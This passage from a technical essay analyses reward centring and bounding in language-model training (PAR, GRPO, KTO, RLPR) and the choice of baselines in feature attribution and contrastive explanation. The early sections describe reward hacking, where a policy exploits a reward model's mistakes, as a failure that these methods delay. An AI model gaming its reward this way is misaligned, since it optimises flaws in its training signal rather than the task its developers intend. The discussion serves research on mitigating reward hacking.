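Log-sigmoid centring is probably better than the win-rate column suggests. Its win rate was 53.8% without the length correction, and it came close to min-max scaling on MT-Bench. It also beat the raw score by a wide margin, as Wang and colleagues had found. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the logarithm, because Fu and colleagues used the 85th percentile as the reference for the log-sigmoid but ordinary responses for PAR. The higher reference keeps the reward nearly linear for longer.

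How much PAR helps also depends on when in training the model is tested. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR adds little to the win rate of the best checkpoint, the best version of the model saved during training. Its main advantage is that the win rate stays high for longer, so a developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with min-max scaling but stayed high with PAR.

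### Bounding and centring

PAR limits the reward and centres it on a reference. Centring alone should not change the best policy, and Wang and colleagues found that it did not change performance. Contrastive rewards, an earlier method that Fu and colleagues describe, should not change the best policy either, because the method only subtracts the average score of several reference responses.

Fu and colleagues found that capping the raw score at 5 was enough to reduce reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. Raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. Min-max scaling may have done so well without a reference response because it effectively strengthens this penalty. Dividing the scores by a range of 10 points, for example, has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 10, and the comparison used a very weak penalty,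 with β at 0.005. Clipping doesn't shrink the differences between scores within its limits, and those limits rise with the policy's average score, so the policy can keep pushing both upwards.

A curved bound needs centring to work. Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw score, and Fu and colleagues found lower win rates for a sigmoid without a reference. Prompt B shows why, since σ(12) and σ(11) differ by about 0.00001, which gives the policy almost no incentive to choose the better response. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, so a rough zero point seems to be enough as long as it removes the offset.

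Even with PAR, a weak penalty leaves room for reward hacking. With β at 0.005 and one reference, raising a response's score from 5 to 6 points above the reference still multiplies its odds in the best policy by e^(0.0042/0.005), or about 2.3. With the raw score, the factor is e^200. PAR greatly reduces the pressure toward higher scores but doesn't remove it, which fits the finding that PAR mostly delays the damage.

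### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Unlike subtracting the group's mean reward, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, s, changes what training optimises.

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and a checker gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantages are:

| Right answers | Right, divided | Wrong, divided | Right, undivided | Wrong, undivided |
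|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

If one of the eight answers is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation s is 0.33, so the right answer's advantage is 0.875/0.33 = 2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the formula gives 0/0. Training software then sets the advantages to zero, so the group has no effect.

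Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how much each group contributes to an update. Each group moves the policy towards its average right answer and away from its average wrong one. They prove that the size of this move is proportional to s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, with division by s, and to s² without it. Since s is 0.33 for a group with one right answer and 0.5 for an evenly split group, dividing raises the first group's influence from 44% of the second's to 66%.

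With large groups, training without the division raises the average success rate p, while training with it raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. A small gain on a problem the model solves 5% or 95% of the time therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain on a problem it solves half the time.

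Researchers call this difficulty bias, though a developer may want the extra weight on hard problems. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, the divided version improved on the hardest ones while the undivided version stalled. They also estimate that, on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect and so provide no training signal.

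Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the size of the differences between rewards. In a group of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1, whether the rewards are 0 and 1 or 0.50 and 0.51. This may help explain why PAR made less difference under GRPO. The sigmoid turns scores of 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference into 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation removes the sigmoid's bound and gives advantages of −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00. The raw scores would give −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the sigmoid changes only the spacing of the advantages.

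Fu and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think PAR helps mainly by keeping the learned value function stable, and GRPO doesn't have one. Under GRPO, two Gemma models were about equally stable with either reward. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score and ended near 0.62 with PAR. With Qwen3-4B, it ended slightly higher with the raw score, at 0.84 compared with 0.81 for PAR. Both explanations fit these results, and an experiment with undivided GRPO could help distinguish them.

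### Bias in mixed groups

A second complaint about GRPO is that the group mean is a biased baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares each advantage with its ideal value, the reward minus the policy's true success rate on the problem. Yang and colleagues consider only groups that contain both right and wrong answers, because the others produce no update. In these groups, the mean reward is on average higher than the true success rate for hard problems, since the all-wrong groups are excluded, and lower for easy ones. The advantages are therefore too low on average for hard problems and too high for easy ones. Yang and colleagues also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

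They say that the group mean is unbiased over all groups. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, the ideal advantage of a right answer is 0.05. In mixed groups of eight, the advantage without division averages 0.145, almost three times too much. But 70% of the time the other seven answers are also right, and the advantage is zero. The average over all groups is therefore 0.044, or seven eighths of the ideal. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, the average for a right answer is 0.83 instead of 0.95, again seven eighths of the ideal.

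This is the uniform shrinkage that a group mean always causes. So without division, the errors in mixed groups do not tilt the average update towards easy problems, unless a developer keeps sampling the same problem until a mixed group appears.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, which compares the group's success rate with a running average over recent training, still improved results. On harder problems it strengthens the advantages of right answers and weakens those of wrong ones, and on easier problems it does the reverse. With GRPO, it raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Replacing the running average with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 kept more than half of the smaller model's gain. The benefit may come simply from extra emphasis on rare successes, whether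 or not the remedy corrects a bias.

### Variants without the division

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation and a separate adjustment for response length. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), Dr. GRPO reduces the biases but makes updates noisier. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the division by the standard deviation when training models to report their confidence, because of difficulty bias and because results were better without it.

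The division can also change where training settles when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, for example through a bonus for unusual answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates this point for a case in which two answers both keep some probability, and finds that dividing moves it by up to 0.19. Trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the calculated values, so the shift is real and predictable. But it did not change steadily with group size, which would make it hard for a developer to correct by hand.

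Other variants keep the division but change the groups it applies to. DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero and samples more problems to replace them. NGRPO, which Shen and colleagues also describe, adds an imaginary response with the highest possible reward to the group. Eight wrong answers and one imaginary right one have a mean of 1/9 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.35 instead of 0. The imaginary response is a constructed reference, much like the filler value that replaces a missing pixel. It gives the group a training signal by assuming that a right answer was possible, but it provides no information about what that answer looks like.

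### Answering without the reasoning

Some rewards explicitly include a case where something is absent, such as the model's reasoning. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reason about questions whose answers a simple program can't check. After the model writes out its reasoning, r is the average probability it gives to the tokens of the known correct answer. This probability may be high just because the answer is easy to guess, so *RLPR* also computes r′, the probability of the same answer without any reasoning. The reward is r − r′, with negative values set to 0.

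If the answer has a probability of 0.6 without reasoning and 0.8 with it, the reward is 0.2. The subtraction is like ablating the reasoning to measure its contribution.

In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, using r alone lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5% to 54.1% on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. Because r′ is the same for every response to a question, it would cancel if rewards weren't cut off at zero. Suppose two pieces of reasoning lead to probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. If r′ is 0.2, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.3, and training favours the second. If r′ is 0.6, both rewards are 0 and the difference has no effect on training. Yu and colleagues also skip questions on which the rewards vary too little, so the cut-off affects which questions the model learns from. The subtraction may also reduce noise, and the experiment doesn't separate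 these effects.

The absent state can be unfamiliar to the model, just as blacked-out pictures can. As the model learns to reason before it answers, direct answers become unusual for it. A low r′ could then reflect the unfamiliar format and make the reasoning look more useful than it was.

### The reference point in KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method from 2024, needs a reference point because its data contain no pairs of responses. Each example is a single response labeled desirable or undesirable. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

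KTO has no separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more likely the policy has become to give it:

r(x, y) = log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

This score's zero point is fixed, because adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt would multiply all the policy's probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer sum to 1. A score of zero means the response is exactly as likely as it was at the start.

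KTO measures gains from a different point, z₀, the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, which equals the average score r of the policy's own responses. The value of a desirable response is proportional to σ(β(r − z₀)) and that of an undesirable one to σ(β(z₀ − r)). Training raises both. As the policy moves away from the starting model, z₀ rises, so a desirable response has to gain more probability to keep the same value. The references in PAR and log-sigmoid centring come from the starting model and stay fixed.

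Computing z₀ exactly would require many new samples, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch and sets negative estimates to zero. All examples in a batch share one reference point. If responses to one prompt typically score 1 and those to another typically score 5, then with a shared z₀ of 3, an ordinary response to the first prompt counts as a loss and an ordinary response to the second counts as a gain.

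## Criteria for choosing a baseline and where they conflict

Researchers have proposed many criteria for choosing a baseline, though *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that they can be unclear. Six criteria recur across attribution, ablation and reward models:

| Criterion | Condition on the baseline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral output | the model's output there equals a chosen neutral value | a black image that scores near zero |
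| No information | it is independent of the input | a constant, or a random training example |
| In distribution | every input or activation the method creates could really occur | a gap filled by a generative model |
| Least damage | it harms average performance as little as possible | the constant used in optimal ablation |
| Invariance | results stay the same after an arbitrary change of units, coordinates or offset | the score of a reference response |
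| Fit to the question | it matches the "rather than" part of the question | a resting ECG, for a question about exercise |

### Neutral output

An output of zero doesn't settle how to divide the total, as the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 2) showed for the bill of 2 hours at a rate of 3. Three natural baselines for that bill, all with an output of 0, disagree even more:

| Baseline (hours, rate) | What it describes | Attribution of hours | Attribution of rate |
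|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no work and no rate | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | a volunteer who works 2 hours | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | someone on the same rate who has not started | 6 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on every row. Other neutral baselines give different results. The baseline (0, b) assigns 3 + b to the hours and 3 − b to the rate, while (a, 0) assigns 3 − 1.5a to the hours and 3 + 1.5a to the rate. By choosing a or b, an analyst can therefore divide the 6 in any way, for example into 13 and −7.

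Sometimes no input has the neutral output. The average prediction is a common choice of neutral value, but Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that there may be no input with that prediction. For example, a model that outputs only 0 or 1 may have an average prediction of 0.5, which it never outputs.

### No information about the input

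Taken strictly, this criterion requires the baseline to be statistically independent of the input. Any constant baseline meets this requirement, so a photograph of a lighthouse is as acceptable as a black image when the input is a goldfinch. People usually also want the baseline to give the model no information, for example by not suggesting any class. But that is a requirement on the model's output, so the same ambiguity remains.

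Independence also rules out some useful baselines, such as a generated healthy scan of the same patient, which deliberately keeps the patient's anatomy.

### Staying in distribution

The criterion of being in distribution applies to every input a method creates, not just to the baseline. For example, a half-and-half blend of two real photographs is out of distribution even though both photographs are in distribution. The criterion also leaves many baselines to choose from, since every training example meets it.

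Staying in distribution conflicts with removing information whenever features depend on each other. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and we want to remove x₂ while keeping x₁. The only value of x₂ that gives a possible input is the value it already has, which removes nothing. In photographs the dependence is looser, so there is a trade-off in which more realistic filler tends to restore more of the removed evidence.

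When criteria conflict, which one to relax depends on the purpose. Watson suggests that a regulator may want to know how a deployed model behaves on a wide range of hypothetical cases, including impossible ones. Someone validating a model may not want to penalise it for handling impossible cases badly.

### Least damage to performance

Optimal ablation combines this criterion with independence from the input. The two criteria together often determine a single value, but that value may not suit the question someone is asking.

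Choosing the baseline that least damages a model's predictions can rule out the comparison a person asks for. Suppose a bill is hours times rate, every job lasts 2 hours, and the rate is 3 or 5 equally often, so bills are 6 or 10. Replacing the rate with a constant 4 makes every bill 8 and gives the lowest possible mean squared error, which is 4. A worker with a rate of 3 asks why her bill is higher than that of a trainee with a rate of 1. Her rate raises the bill by 6 − 2 = 4 compared with the trainee's rate, but lowers it by 2 compared with the constant 4. Setting every rate to 1 would give a mean squared error of 40, ten times the minimum, so the trainee's rate fails the least-damage criterion.

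### Invariance to arbitrary changes

A zero baseline failed this criterion for pixel values in the input-shift test on handwritten digits. Recoding a category can also make a zero baseline fail. Suppose a model adds 2 to a score for men and codes men as 1 and women as 0. With a zero baseline, the attribution to a man's sex is 2. Swapping the codes and adjusting the model to match changes the attribution to 0. With the mean as the baseline and equal numbers of men and women, the attribution is 1 under both codings. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* also uses gender coding to show this advantage of the mean.

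However, the mean is not invariant to every transformation of the data. The average of two incomes, 10,000 and 1,000,000, is 505,000. If an analyst first takes logarithms, as is common with incomes, the average of the logarithms corresponds to an income of 100,000.

Choosing a particular case as the baseline, such as one actual applicant, avoids this problem because the applicant is the same person in any encoding. Single-baseline Shapley values then do not change with the encoding. Integrated gradients may change, because a straight line in one encoding can be a curve in another. For the bill with baseline (1, 1), both methods give (2, 3). Replacing the hours and the rate with their logarithms leaves the Shapley values at (2, 3) but changes the integrated gradients to about (1.93, 3.07).

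A network's internal layers have no natural coordinates. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on attribution between layers, therefore proposes a further axiom: if we rotate the coordinates so that an activation vector lies along one axis, that axis should get all the attribution. The post argues that only the straight-line path of integrated gradients satisfies this axiom. But the axiom assumes a baseline, because the activation vector must be measured from some starting point.

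The post offers no principled way to choose that baseline, and notes that the two obvious candidates, zero and the mean, can be inconsistent across layers. A sigmoid turns 0 into ½, so a zero baseline in one layer doesn't produce a zero baseline in the next. If an activation is +1 or −1 equally often and the next layer squares it, the mean is 0 in the first layer and 1 in the second, but squaring the first mean gives 0. Running the network on one baseline input and using the activations it produces in every layer would make the baselines consistent, but someone would still have to choose that input.

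One commenter on the post would give up completeness instead. A baseline would still be necessary, because an ablation score needs a replacement value even though it doesn't have to satisfy completeness.

### What attributions cannot establish

Even a baseline that met all these criteria would leave much of a model's behaviour unknown. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves if the class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks meet this condition. The theorems cover three common tasks: describing how the model responds near an input, detecting whether it relies on a spurious feature, and advising someone on how to get a different decision.

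A model with one feature shows the main idea. Let the input be 2 and the baseline 0.

1. With only one feature, completeness makes the attribution f(2) − f(0).
2. Let f(x) = 2x. Let g(x) = 4x up to x = 1.5, and 12 − 4x from then on. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 4 at the input, so both attributions are 4.
3. Raising the feature from 2 to 2.5 raises f to 5 but lowers g to 2.
4. Suppose someone who sees an attribution of 4 predicts a rise with probability q. The prediction is right for f with probability q and for g with probability 1 − q. These add up to 1, just as they would for someone who guessed without seeing the attribution.

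A baseline of 1 would distinguish f from g, because their attributions would be 2 and 0. But it would not distinguish f from a third function that equals f at 1 and 2 and peaks in between. The argument holds whenever the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood we are asking about and the possible models can vary freely within it. Linearity extends the argument to sums of one-feature functions.

The theorems show only that the difference in output between the input and the baseline need not indicate how the model behaves near the input. They describe the worst case in a class of models, so they don't show how often this happens in trained networks. They also don't make the attribution of 4 wrong, since the output is 4 higher at the input than at the baseline.

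The result doesn't show that disagreement among attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite it for that claim. In the example, all complete methods give the same answer, 4, and you can't tell from any of them whether the output would rise.

### Narrowing the task or the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly to solve it, which can work better than complex attribution methods. Here, one extra run at 2.5 shows whether the output rises. This also measures a difference from a reference state, but the task determines which state to use.

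Another response is to assume more about the model. If we know it is a straight line, an attribution of 4 over a distance of 2 means that the slope is 2. A weaker assumption can also be enough. Suppose the slope changes by at most β for each unit of x. If A is the attribution and d is the distance from baseline to input, A/d is the average slope between them, and the slope at the input is within βd/2 of that average:

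| Attribution A | Distance d | Limit β | Possible slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | −8 to 12 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 to 3 |

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a related result for several features. Under some conditions, a complete, sensitive and linear attribution equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus an error whose bound is proportional to the model's maximum curvature.

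The last row of the table shows an advantage of nearby baselines. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) restricts the baseline to a neighbourhood of the input to avoid counter-intuitive attributions. But a nearby baseline leaves only a small difference to explain. Comparing a photograph of a goldfinch with a nearly identical photograph doesn't explain why the model classified it as a goldfinch rather than an empty branch.

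Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study which assumptions are enough to make an explanation informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample that the explained prediction alone would allow. Marginal Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when depth is limited. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K different outputs, so fixing its predictions on enough other inputs limits which attributions it can produce.

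The negative result also holds for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, so it is not caused by interactions between features. It holds there even though each Shapley value equals that feature's own contribution minus its average. The positive result is limited, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts predictions only in a tiny region around the input. A depth limit therefore guarantees that the attributions contain some information about the model, but not enough to answer a particular question.

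Günther and colleagues also study data in which two features are always equal. For functions that are constant on each cell of a grid and have a known average output, marginal Shapley values give no information about predictions on real inputs. The values sum to the prediction minus the average, which the user already knows. How that total is divided between the features depends on inputs where they differ. Such inputs never occur, so the model's output on them can be anything without changing a real prediction.

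*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing to groups instead. In the bill example, replacing the hours, the rate or both with 0 lowers the bill at (2, 3) by 6 each time. Separate scores of 6 would add up to 12, twice the effect of removing both, while one score of 6 for the pair is correct. The pair also gets 6 from all three neutral baselines, so grouping removes that ambiguity. But it gets 5 from (1, 1), and a single score doesn't show whether the hours or the rate mattered more.

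### The baseline as part of the question

On the contrastive view, an explanation answers a question of the form "why this output and not that one?", and the baseline specifies the alternative. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, trace this view to cognitive psychology. They argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately instead of accepting whatever an attribution method uses. Their procedure therefore starts with a contrastive question, which determines the reference distribution.

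Kumar and colleagues draw on similar research suggesting that people ask for explanations when an outcome is unexpected compared with some alternative, called the foil. Standard Shapley values explain why the model predicted f(x) rather than its average output, so the average output is the implicit foil.

On this view, different baselines can give different attributions without contradicting each other. The question "Why is the bill 6 rather than 0?" is compatible with all three neutral baselines. Asking "Why is the bill 6, when a volunteer's two hours cost nothing?" leaves only (2, 0), which attributes the difference to the rate. A question therefore has to specify a case or a population for comparison, because an output alone may not determine the baseline.

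The question being asked can also settle conflicts between the other criteria. An auditor who asks whether a model uses a particular column can accept impossible inputs. A doctor who asks how a scan differs from a healthy one needs a realistic baseline. A researcher who asks how well a model could do a task without a component's information has a reason to use the constant that harms performance least.

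Averaging attributions over a reference distribution can hide differences between the individual baselines. For the model f(x, y) = xy at the input (2, 3), the baselines (2, 0) and (0, 3) give attributions of (0, 6) and (6, 0). If the two baselines are equally likely, the average is (3, 3), the same as the attribution from the single baseline (0, 0). Merrick and Taly therefore compute attributions for each reference before summarising them, which makes such differences visible.

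Watson also lets the person's preferences influence the baseline. In an example about diabetes, two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical measurements, but Bert doesn't want to give up carbohydrates and Ernie doesn't want to give up fat. Using different reference groups for each gives attributions of 94.9 for body mass index and 29.2 for blood pressure for Bert, and 42.6 and 66.9 for Ernie. Each explanation points to the diet its recipient would prefer. This may help them act, but the model made the same prediction for both, and their preferences had no effect on how it did so.

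### When nobody states a contrast

Many people who request explanations may not have a contrasting outcome in mind, though Watson takes it "more or less for granted" that they do. A rejected loan applicant may simply ask why, and even adding "rather than accepted" doesn't specify which accepted applicants to compare them with. Albini and colleagues note that US credit regulations require lenders to explain an adverse decision by its key factors, which implies a contrast with approval but doesn't specify a reference group. An analyst then has to choose the group, and can choose one that hides an embarrassing feature, like the employer in the earlier example who compared applicants only with experienced women.

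Watson proposes choosing the reference group whose attributions give the person the highest expected reward. One of Watson's examples shows a weakness in this rule. A 21-year-old Black defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. Suing is worth 5 if the score is biased and −1 if it is not, and not suing is worth 0. Watson compares the full dataset with a reference group of 356 young defendants who had earlier offences but lower predicted risk. The second group gives a larger gap between the attributions of race for Black and white defendants, so the defendant becomes more confident that the score is biased. Watson concludes that the second group is preferable because it gives suing a higher expected reward.

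The defendant should sue whenever the probability of bias is above 1/6, and both backgrounds lead to that decision. If the probability rises from 50% to 70%, for example, the expected reward rises from 2 to 3.2, but only because the defendant has become more optimistic. If we chose the background by expected reward, a misleading one that raised the probability further would be better still. Comparing the defendant with similar people who got lower scores is reasonable because it fits the question, not because it strengthens the case for suing.

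The contrastive view makes the choice of baseline explicit but does not prevent people from abusing it. One safeguard is to fix the reference group before anyone sees the attributions. Another is to let the person affected, or an independent auditor, request a different group.

### Reporting the choice

At a minimum, researchers should say what they chose. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist has ten items, and its third asks for the baseline or reference distribution, including the number of samples. The others cover:

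- the model, the output to explain, and what counts as a feature
- the way of representing absent features, and the path or sampling method
- the axioms that the method satisfies, and its approximation error
- a check that attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- known weaknesses that apply to the study

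Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state the baseline or if they present their attributions as canonical. Otherwise, attributions computed with different baselines are correct answers to different questions. This seems too lenient, because the employer could comply by stating that the background contained only experienced women. Disclosure would help an alert reader notice the problem, but the explanation would still hide the discrimination.

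Their worked examples also leave out details. One explains a credit model using 1,000 reference samples from the training data and reports "no sampling error". The calculation is exact for those 1,000 rows, but another sample could give different attributions. The other explains an image classifier with a blurred baseline and reports an insertion score of 0.74 without stating what replaced the missing pixels in the test.

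The checklist doesn't explicitly include the contrastive question or the output at the baseline. That output is easy to report and shows how large a difference the attributions explain. The checklist also doesn't include repeating the analysis with other baselines, which is the most direct way to find out whether a conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

### Checking which conclusions survive

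Suppose a lender's risk score is late payments + debt − income, in suitable units. An applicant with 2 late payments, a debt of 5 and an income of 3 scores 4, and the lender rejects the application. The applicant asks why the score is higher than those of accepted applicants. Three reference groups fit the question, with these average values:

| Accepted applicants | Late payments | Debt | Income | Average score |
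|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Same age group | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Most similar | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The model is linear, so each attribution is the feature's weight times its difference from the group average:

| Accepted applicants | Late payments | Debt | Income | Total to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Same age group | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Most similar | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

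Late payments and debt raise the score in all three comparisons, so the lender can report that conclusion without saying which group it used. The claim that debt was the main reason does not hold in all three, because debt comes first in one, ties in another and comes second in the third. The effect of income changes sign between comparisons. The lender can still report it by explaining that the applicant earns less than accepted applicants in general but more than those of the same age.

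A check that compares results across baselines should include only baselines that fit the question. Using an applicant with zero income and zero debt as the baseline might change every attribution without explaining why this application failed when others succeeded. Nearly identical baselines make agreement almost certain, as in the EEG study whose zero baseline was also the average signal. The analyst should therefore justify each baseline and also list those that produced inconvenient results.

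Sarpong and Commey recommend keeping the baseline fixed when comparing attribution methods, because two methods with different baselines measure different quantities, so their disagreement may reveal nothing about the model.

A researcher can do the same kind of check for ablation by repeating an experiment with several replacement values. For reward models, the check is needed only where the offset doesn't cancel, for example when a developer transforms the scores. Testing another reference response may then require another training run.
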